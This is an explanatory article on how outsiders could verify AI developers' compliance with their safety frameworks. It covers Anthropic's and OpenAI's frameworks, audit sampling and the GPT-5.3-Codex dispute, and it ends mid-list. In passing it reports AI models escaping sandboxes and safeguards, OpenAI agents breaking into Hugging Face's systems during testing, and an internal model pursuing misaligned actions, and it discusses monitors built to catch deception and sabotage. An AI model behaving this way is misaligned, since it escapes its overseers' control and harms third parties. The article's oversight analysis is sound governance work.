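# Independent verification of compliance with AI developers' safety frameworks

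## What a safety framework promises and who could check it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta have frameworks too. The companies write these documents themselves and revise them often. Most of the promises concern work inside the company, such as tests that staff should run, reports that executives should read before a release, and protections that should surround a model, and outsiders see little of this work. Independent verification of compliance means that someone other than the developer gathers enough evidence to tell whether the company did what it promised.

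### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks cover the same five things, though in different terms: the risks in scope, the capability thresholds, the safeguards, who decides, and what the company will disclose. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers duties once a model reaches it. The scope is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that gives one user bad medical advice falls outside it, even if the user is seriously harmed.

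Biological weapons are a good example of how the parts fit together in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. The risk is that people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree use a model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help such people do this. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers; access controls for the trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from the screening; and bounties for people who find a way around it.

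Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, approve each risk report. In the report, Anthropic argues how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk. The two then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing the board. Anthropic publishes a version of the report every three to six months. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, for instance, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

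OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, its framework requires it to "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision,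 and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning, with redactions or summaries where it finds them necessary.

Many of these duties apply before the public has heard of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

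Some statements in a safety framework are not promises, and Anthropic has been fairly open about this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, describing the new version as a voluntary framework with new measures for transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, goals on which it will publicly grade itself ("not hard commitments"), and recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This changes what can be verified, since a company cannot breach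 a recommendation. The policy now contains less about the level of risk Anthropic will tolerate and more about reports, reviews and approvals, which are easier to check but less informative about danger.

Both companies also leave themselves room to react to rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company weaken its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. A company can therefore lower its safeguards and still comply with its framework.

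Finally, developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's version log lists four more versions between the rewrite of 24 February and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Compliance means doing what the framework in force at the time required, so even a small edit can change whether a developer complied. Until July, Anthropic had to share the full, unredacted risk report with all staff who hold its regular clearance. Now it must share that report with at least 200 employees and give the others a minimally redacted copy. Sending the full report to only 200 people and the redacted copy to the others would have broken the policy in June but met it in August.

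### Four different questions

People who call for outside checks on AI companies may have any of four questions in mind. Would following the company's safety framework keep the risk low? Did the company follow it? Is the model safe? Are the company's public statements true?

All four come up with OpenAI's Astra model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the forthcoming model might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did, the first of the company's models to get that designation.

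Anyone can argue from the text alone about whether the framework is adequate, including whether Critical is the right point at which to stop development and whether the chief executive should have the last word. Checking compliance requires knowing what happened inside OpenAI that summer, specifically whether the company had specified a Critical standard and whether it halted development until it had one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened safeguards. That is relevant, but an outsider would still need to know what other work on Astra continued, when somebody approved the new standard, and whether the duty to halt began with the first warning or only with the formal finding.

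Astra's safety depends on the model and the protections around it. An evaluator, an organisation that tests models or safeguards, can study both without reading internal memos. To find out whether OpenAI's statements were true, somebody would have to compare the two announcements with the test results and events behind them.

Whether a company follows its safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the company's models are safe are separate questions. A company may follow a weak framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model. It may also break a rule without causing harm. In 2024, for example, Anthropic listed a few cases where it had not met the letter of its own policy and judged that they posed minimal risk.

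Verifying compliance means checking whether a company followed its framework. A company that promptly announces its own breach has told the truth but still failed to comply. The truth of public statements matters to compliance where the framework itself makes honesty or disclosure a duty. OpenAI's framework requires it to publish its test results and reasoning, so a misleading account of the tests would be a breach. When Anthropic describes a protection in a risk report, it commits to keeping its practice in line with the description, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations.

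The same confusion affects outside checks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* defines a compliance review as an independent external party's assessment of whether a developer is complying with its safety framework. Anthropic plans one about once a year, limited to its "main procedural commitments", and states that the review will not look at substantive outcomes. Separately, it wants outside experts to comment on the quality of the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions in its risk reports. Those experts could find the reasoning poor even in a year when Anthropic had followed every procedure. Much of what the press calls independent assessment is a third kind of check. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026, one of them, Apollo Research, was to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers'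 intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That work is valuable for model safety, but it would not show whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had received the right report before a release.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

When frameworks were purely voluntary, a company that breached its own mainly risked embarrassment, but that has begun to change. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

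One consequence is that a developer may now have two documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. In its 2025 version OpenAI moved risks from persuasion out of scope, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for harmful manipulation. Anthropic similarly deals with the Californian requirements in separate documents. Anyone checking whether a company kept its promises therefore has to say which document they mean, and a regulator may have power over only one of them.

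The other change came from the companies' own laboratories. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described OpenAI and other leading developers as under growing scrutiny over models that had escaped safeguards and sandboxes, and reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Singer and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when the Californian law passed are now "serious, documented concerns". The incidents bear on compliance because they happened during internal testing, the stage that frameworks increasingly cover and outsiders see least.

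Governments and companies responded with more promises of outside checking. In September, for example, six companies signed a commitment to independent audits at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California sued OpenAI in November. But Kumari wrote that month in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place within the companies that develop the models.

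### Who could check, and what they can see

A company's own compliance staff generally see the most but are the least independent. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of noncompliance with the company's framework and also approves decisions about models, which those reports may concern. The policy tries to address this conflict by letting staff go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and by requiring that a board member be among the recipients of any complaint about the officer personally.

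Ordinary employees see less, and how much they see depends on the company. At Anthropic, they can at least read the risk report with few redactions. At OpenAI, any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

Outside reviewers see what the developer agrees to show them. Under its November agreements, OpenAI offers assessors model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro. But none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).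 Apollo Research also has to involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with employees outside an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

| Who could check | What they can normally see | What they normally miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's compliance staff and board | Internal test reports, records of decisions, noncompliance reports | Whatever nobody recorded or reported; they also belong to the organisation whose conduct they judge |
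| Outside reviewers | What their agreement with the developer opens to them, often models, documents and some staff | Everyday internal messages, staff outside the agreement |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Frameworks, published test results, redacted risk reports, accounts from insiders | Redacted passages and most internal records |
| Current and former employees | Their own team's work, some internal reports | Work in other compartments; confidentiality duties may limit what they can pass on |
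| Government AI institutes | Models that developers hand over for testing, sometimes before release | How the company reached its decisions |
| Regulators | Documents and incident reports that the law obliges companies to supply, and more during an investigation or lawsuit | Promises and events outside the law's scope |

Companies may limit reviewers' access even when they have nothing to hide. An outsider with copies of a developer's most sensitive files is one more target for thieves. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks, extra cost and damage to reputation as the main drawbacks of letting a reviewer in, and argues that practices from other industries can partly reduce them.

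How much access a checker needs depends on the promise. Anyone can check online whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months of the last one. Anthropic's policy also provides for the chief executive to receive internal staff feedback along with the report before approving it. To confirm that this happened, a checker has to see the company's records or talk to the people involved.

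## Turning a written promise into something that can be checked

Before reviewers ask a company for documents, they have to work out what it promised by splitting its framework into separate requirements. One sentence may contain several duties, and the details of a single duty may be spread across sections. For each requirement, reviewers need to write down the version of the framework in force at the time, the trigger that brings the duty into effect, the act required, the deadline, the person responsible, and the record that would prove the act took place. If they can't fill in one of these, their verdict on that requirement will probably be weak.

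### A promise with a date

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 19 September 2023 until version 2.0 replaced it on 15 October 2024, contains a good example. Anthropic committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from tools.

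That sentence contains two requirements, and the three-month one is much easier to check. If one round of tests ended on 1 March and the next on 4 June, the company missed its 1 June deadline by three days, and two dated test reports are enough to prove it. In a very similar case, Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than scheduled.

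Even this rule is ambiguous. Anthropic mentioned earlier tests on a model similar to Claude 2 without dating them, so the first three months could run from those tests or from the day the policy took effect. The rule also doesn't specify whether Anthropic had to start or finish the tests within three months. A reader of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the three-month rule applied while a model was still in training or only afterwards. Reviewers can handle such ambiguities by writing down beforehand which reading they will use, then checking whether another reading would change the verdict.

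The fourfold rule is harder to check because better training methods raise effective compute just as extra chips do. If a company doubles its hardware and also makes training twice as efficient, effective compute has quadrupled and a test is due, although the hardware records show only a doubling. A reviewer therefore needs the company's own estimates of effective compute, and has to ask who made them and when. The rule also sets no deadline in days for finishing the tests. But Anthropic explained that it chose fourfold because it was aiming for a safety margin of six times effective compute, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. If the tests ended only after effective compute had grown sixfold, a reviewer could fairly object that this defeated the purpose of the margin.

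Later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are harder to check. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to test its models "routinely" and to test them fully once they had become "notably more capable", defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The full tests and the decision based on them "should ideally be concluded within about a month", so a company that took seven weeks would not clearly have broken the rule. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, called "routinely" problematic and wanted a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Anthropic said it had lengthened the interval because testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a reasonable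 complaint, since a reviewer who confirms that a company met its deadline learns little about the quality of the tests.

### A promise that rests on judgement

In version 3.4, Anthropic instead asks developers for "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. For example, the developer of a model that has reached the biological weapons threshold should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or by stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is a recommendation to the industry and is not binding. But Anthropic also uses the phrase in a commitment, in an appendix on competitors. The commitment applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Broadly, a highly capable model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire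 research staff at competitive cost or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| | Testing interval (version 1.0) | Strong argument (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 19 September 2023 to 14 October 2024 | From 8 July 2026 |
| Trigger | Three months, or a fourfold jump in effective compute | A highly capable model, now or imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
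| Act required | Test for the dangerous capabilities of the next safety level | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; delay development and release as needed |
| Deadline | Three months; none in days for the compute trigger | None; the duty lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Person responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
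| Record | Dated test reports, training logs, the officer's quarterly reports to the board | The written argument, staff feedback, dated approval, evidence about competitors |
| What a reviewer could conclude | Met, or missed by so many days | An argument existed and the right people approved it; its strength is a matter of opinion |

The first difficulty in checking the strong argument is establishing when it is required. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. A reviewer can ask whether anyone considered the question, when, and on what evidence, but if nobody did, there will be no record to review. Other triggers in version 3.4 also depend on Anthropic's judgement. For example, it must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model it uses internally poses significantly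 greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. A reviewer can count 30 days from the determination, but would struggle to show that Anthropic should have made it a month earlier.

The blogger Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises a "strong" argument and also decides what counts as one. That is accurate, because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

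Until they do, a reviewer can still check whether a written argument existed before the decision and whether the two executives saw staff objections before approving it. The reviewer can also check whether the argument covers the points Anthropic expects, such as evidence that users cannot easily get around the safeguards. If all three checks pass, the reviewer can conclude that Anthropic followed its procedure for producing and approving an argument. Any judgment of the argument's strength is an expert opinion, and the reviewer should label it as one.

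Anthropic has a case for writing the policy this way. Earlier versions defined safety levels with specific lists of controls, which the company came to find "overly rigid" for capabilities that do not exist yet. A company can meet every item on a list and still lack an essential safeguard. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer read the standard in the policy, because it now depends on what two executives find convincing.

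### Goals that the company grades itself

Version 3.4 also obliges Anthropic to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements with target dates. These goals are "not hard commitments", so missing one is not a breach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports Anthropic as saying that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. However, Anthropic must publish the roadmap, report whether it achieved the goals, and discuss any failures in its risk reports. A reviewer should list the goal and the reporting duty as separate requirements.

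Anthropic (2026) grades its own work in the roadmap's log of updates, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive page, keeps the original wording of the goals, so anyone can compare the grades with what was promised. One goal, due on 1 October 2026, concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Among other things, the company planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution and to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models are well behaved, which means attacking those arguments to find weaknesses. On 19 October it retired the goal without grading it as met or missed. It reported that it had red-teamed its arguments less extensively than intended, and that it no longer ran the data checks routinely because they had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. A reviewer could conclude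 that Anthropic had not met part of the goal by the target date, that it had disclosed this, and that the shortfall was not a breach.

The grades developers give themselves also need checking. Ten days before the first phase of a security research project was due, Anthropic moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September and gave its reasons. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, which involved a prototype of a highly secure working environment. It added that it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the goal. Whether it achieved the goal depends on how much weight a reader gives to those controls.

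A vague aim becomes checkable if the company settles on a measurable comparison. Another of Anthropic's goals was to have an internal method for getting past its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders who compete for its bounties. Anthropic ran its automated system on 8 bounty questions against 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. An outsider with access could repeat this test. The best single submission is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for the combined ability of hundreds of people.

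### Existence, design and operation

Companies usually meet a recurring requirement through a control, which is a routine or piece of software meant to make the required act happen. Auditors test whether the control exists, whether its design is sound, and whether it operated effectively.

Under the fourfold rule, for example, a developer might use software that alerts the testing team whenever effective compute has quadrupled. To test existence, a reviewer confirms in a single visit that the software is running and that somebody receives the alerts. To test design, the reviewer asks whether the control would work if everybody used it as intended. Software that counts only chips would fail, since it would miss the gains from better training methods. To test operating effectiveness, the reviewer looks at a whole period, say a year, and checks that an alert went out each time compute quadrupled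 and that a test followed, because the team might have ignored alerts in the busy weeks before a release.

Compliance is about what a company did while a framework was in force, so only the test of operation can establish it. A published policy, a job title or a reporting channel is evidence only that a control exists. Few published promises are as specific about the kind of test as Anthropic's for the security of models at its ASL-3 safety level. In version 2.2 of its framework, the company wrote that it expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", along with independent testing by people who would try to break in.

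### Limited and reasonable assurance

A review also has to make clear how much confidence its verdict deserves. Accountants distinguish two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states positively that the company complied in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mainly interviews and checks for anything that looks odd, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention suggesting that the company failed to comply. Casual readers may think the two statements mean the same thing.

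For the testing interval, limited assurance might mean interviewing the Responsible Scaling Officer, reading the quarterly reports and checking that the dates look plausible. Reasonable assurance would mean obtaining the test logs and training records, recalculating every interval and looking for untested training runs.

Both grades of assurance need criteria clear enough for two competent reviewers to reach much the same answer. "Strong argument" is too vague to meet that standard, however long the reviewer spends on it. Anthropic plans a yearly outside review of its "main procedural commitments", but its policy does not specify a grade of assurance. In version 2.2, Anthropic added that it expected to keep adjusting the exact list of commitments because nobody had done such a review before.

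### What a sample can prove

Some duties come up so rarely that a reviewer can check every instance. Version 1.0 required a quarterly report to the board and lasted about thirteen months, so there are only about four reports to read. Other duties may come up thousands of times. For example, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. If staff had to approve each exemption in writing and the log held 4,000 approvals, reading them all might be impractical, so the reviewer would check a random sample.

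If a fraction p of the records is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n records are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants a sample so large that, if the failure rate were as high as p, a clean result would come up no more than one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 58 records is 0.95^58, or about 0.051, which is just above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence. For 59 records the chance is about 0.049, so 59 records without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. For a rate of 1%, the reviewer needs 299 records without a failure. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a close approximation of these sample sizes, 60 and 300. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 records to give 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

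If 1% of the 4,000 approvals were faulty, 40 people would have had access they should not have had, and a sample of 59 would still contain no faulty approvals about 55% of the time. That risk may be tolerable for a minor paperwork rule. With biological weapons, a single wrong exemption could matter, so a reviewer would do better to check every exemption than to sample. Any sample also has to be drawn at random, because the calculation does not hold if the company picks the 59 records.

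The calculation also fails if the log is incomplete. Suppose all 4,000 approvals in the log were proper, but staff granted another 400 exemptions informally and never recorded them. The real failure rate is 400 in 4,400, or about 9%. A reviewer who sampled 299 entries from the log would find no failures and report with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. Reading all 4,000 entries would not reveal the problem. Such omissions are also unlikely to be random, since a person who skips the approval will probably skip the log as well.

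Reviewers can look for missing approvals and tests by starting from a record that the company keeps for some other purpose. For exemptions, that might be the system's list of accounts whose traffic bypasses the classifiers, and the reviewer would look for an approval for each account. For capability tests, usage records from the computing clusters would show the training runs, and each run that met the trigger for testing should have a test report. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals is to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. These records would make such checks far easier if reviewers could use them.

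Developers also have to keep records until a reviewer can examine them. For ASL-3 models, version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days. If the company kept logs only for that minimum period, a reviewer who came once a year could examine logs from about one month of the year.

### When the verdict is "cannot be determined"

Sometimes a reviewer does everything right and still cannot say whether the company complied, and amendments to the policy are one cause. A reviewer covering January to July 2026 has to match each event to one of six versions of Anthropic's policy, which is often laborious but possible. Version 3.0, for example, required Anthropic's risk reports to cover every model that was publicly available when the report came out. Version 3.4 sets a cut-off date up to 30 days earlier, so a report can now leave out a model released the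 week before.

Other amendments leave gaps. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and clarified it in July. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress level. It said this question had come up in discussion, so the April text had evidently not settled it. If those conditions existed in June, a reviewer could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold at the time, and should not apply the July clarification retroactively.

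A developer can also amend a commitment while a deadline is running. Under the original wording of the Constitution goal, Anthropic planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. From 10 July, the 90 days ran instead from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic had changed the internal text on 1 June, the public version would have been due by 30 August under the old wording, but would have no due date under the new wording until Anthropic deployed a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic did not specify which rule governs a change made before the switch.

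Waivers, which are temporary permissions to depart from a requirement, cause similar trouble. Under the same goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before the alignment audit is complete, as long as staff finish the audit and seek approval again "within a reasonable period of time". To check a waiver, a reviewer needs to know who granted it, when, for which model and when it expires. Without the date it was granted, the reviewer cannot tell a waiver from a breach that an executive excused afterwards.

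Finally, the framework leaves some words undefined. In version 1.0, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own if it succeeded in half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic later replaced those placeholder tasks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the company's admission that the old policy could be read as also requiring a formal policy update, along with its view that the new tests were stronger. Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on which reading is used. Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settled unintentional ambiguities, so one of the people under review might also be choosing the interpretation. An interpretation written down before the event deserves much more weight than one given after the reviewer has asked.

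A reviewer should report undetermined requirements separately from those that were met. Each entry should give the exact wording and version, the possible readings, the verdict under each, and the evidence or clarification that would settle the matter. It should also identify the cause, because the company can fix missing records by keeping better ones but has to amend unclear text. Requirements whose trigger never occurred should have their own category, because there was nothing to comply with. Suppose a reviewer examines 40 requirements and finds 25 met, 2 missed, 4 never triggered and 9 undetermined. A summary that mentioned only the 2 missed requirements would make the company look far better than the evidence supports, because it would leave out the 9 undetermined ones.

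A company with poor records would benefit from this category, because it would get "cannot be determined" where a company with good records would get "not met". Reviewers can limit this by checking record-keeping itself wherever the framework requires it. For example, Anthropic must document every report of possible noncompliance and what it found. If that document is missing, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the report was justified, but can still record a breach of the duty to document it.

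## What outsiders can establish from the public record

Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups can check a framework one requirement at a time, as an inside reviewer would, but only against what companies and others have published. They will therefore reach a verdict of "cannot be determined" more often than an inside reviewer would. They can still check some promises completely, and companies sometimes publish evidence against themselves.

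### The order of work

An outsider first needs the version of the framework that was in force on the day in question. Anthropic keeps a log of its versions, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a change log. Archived copies help with pages that companies edit without notice. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, stores dated copies of company policies, each with a hash, a code computed from the text so that changing any word changes the code. A person still has to check what changed. On 11 August 2026 the tracker recorded an update to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI had only swapped the featured article on the web page.

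Comparing versions of a framework can reveal edits that matter later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post comparing the 2025 text with the previous version, noted a new group of "Research Categories". One of them is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had previously covered it under "Model Autonomy". The edit removed it from the group of risks that the company tracks most closely, and less than a year later it was at the centre of a public dispute.

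The outsider next lists releases, incidents and changes to the framework by date. They then read what the company published about each event, look for tests that others have run, and ask the company to comment before reaching a verdict. Each of these sources can prove only some things.

| Source | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Archived framework versions | The exact wording on a given date | What the company meant, or whether staff followed it |
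| Release dates | Whether a required publication came before or after a release | When staff began using the model inside the company |
| System cards (the documents that developers publish with their models, describing tests and safeguards) | What the company claims to have done, and the shortfalls it admits | That staff ran the tests well, or that the company published every bad result |
| Risk reports | That the company published its argument on time | What the redacted passages contain, or whether executives read staff objections |
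| Incident disclosures | That a failure happened at least once | How many similar failures nobody noticed |
| Outside tests of released models | How the product behaved on the day of the test | How unreleased models behave, or what protects them inside the company |

Promises to publish are the easiest for outsiders to check, because checking them requires no inside access. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group METR. At least eight of the twenty had not yet kept the promise.

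A promise that includes a number and a named test is nearly as easy to check. Gallagher describes one in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Whether xAI broke its rule depends on whether the framework exempted coding models at the time of the release, which anyone can check in the archived text.

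Incident disclosures need careful reading. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models, while in use inside the company, had pursued misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what its developers or users wanted. It then replayed a small set of these cases with new monitoring, which it said caught considerably more of the actions and missed only some that OpenAI judged low in severity. The disclosure is good evidence that the model misbehaved, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. It is weaker evidence that the new monitoring works, because OpenAI selected the cases and graded the severity itself.

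Outsiders cannot establish some things from the public record, however careful they are. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or allows a reader to tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They conclude that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, partly because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential.

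### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High and to activate "the associated safeguards".

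The dispute is about which safeguards those were. A table in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists the risk that each threshold brings in one column and the safeguards it requires in another. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the required safeguards include protection against misuse before external release and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Autonomy is mentioned only in the risk column, as part of the risk that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks.

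The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had crossed the threshold without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. In the group's own account, Gallagher writes that the High classification "should have triggered misalignment safeguards". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further arguments from the group. It claimed that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

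OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated such autonomy. The company based its conclusion about autonomy on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

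Based on the text alone, the Midas Project's reading is better. A requirement normally applies as written, and the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The risk column gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it describes the danger the safeguards exist to prevent, and part of that danger depends on autonomy. The problem is that OpenAI published this interpretation together with the model that the interpretation excused from the requirement.

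A second passage in the framework gives neither side much support. In the table of research categories, the entry for long-range autonomy provides for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked field. Taken literally, this would cover every High model, including earlier ones that OpenAI had already treated as High in biology, but it could also apply only to High models that have long-range autonomy. Because the column is headed "Potential response", the entry is poor grounds for alleging a breach.

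The strongest evidence that the safeguards fell short came from OpenAI. It disclosed that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it could detect bad behaviour but not block it as it happened, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. But OpenAI also described safety training, sandboxes and work on detecting misalignment, and an outsider cannot tell whether these and the monitoring together would have met the High standard.

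The model's autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The system card also contains mixed evidence from other tests:

- In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model passed 80% of scenarios, up from about 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
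- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) observed the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

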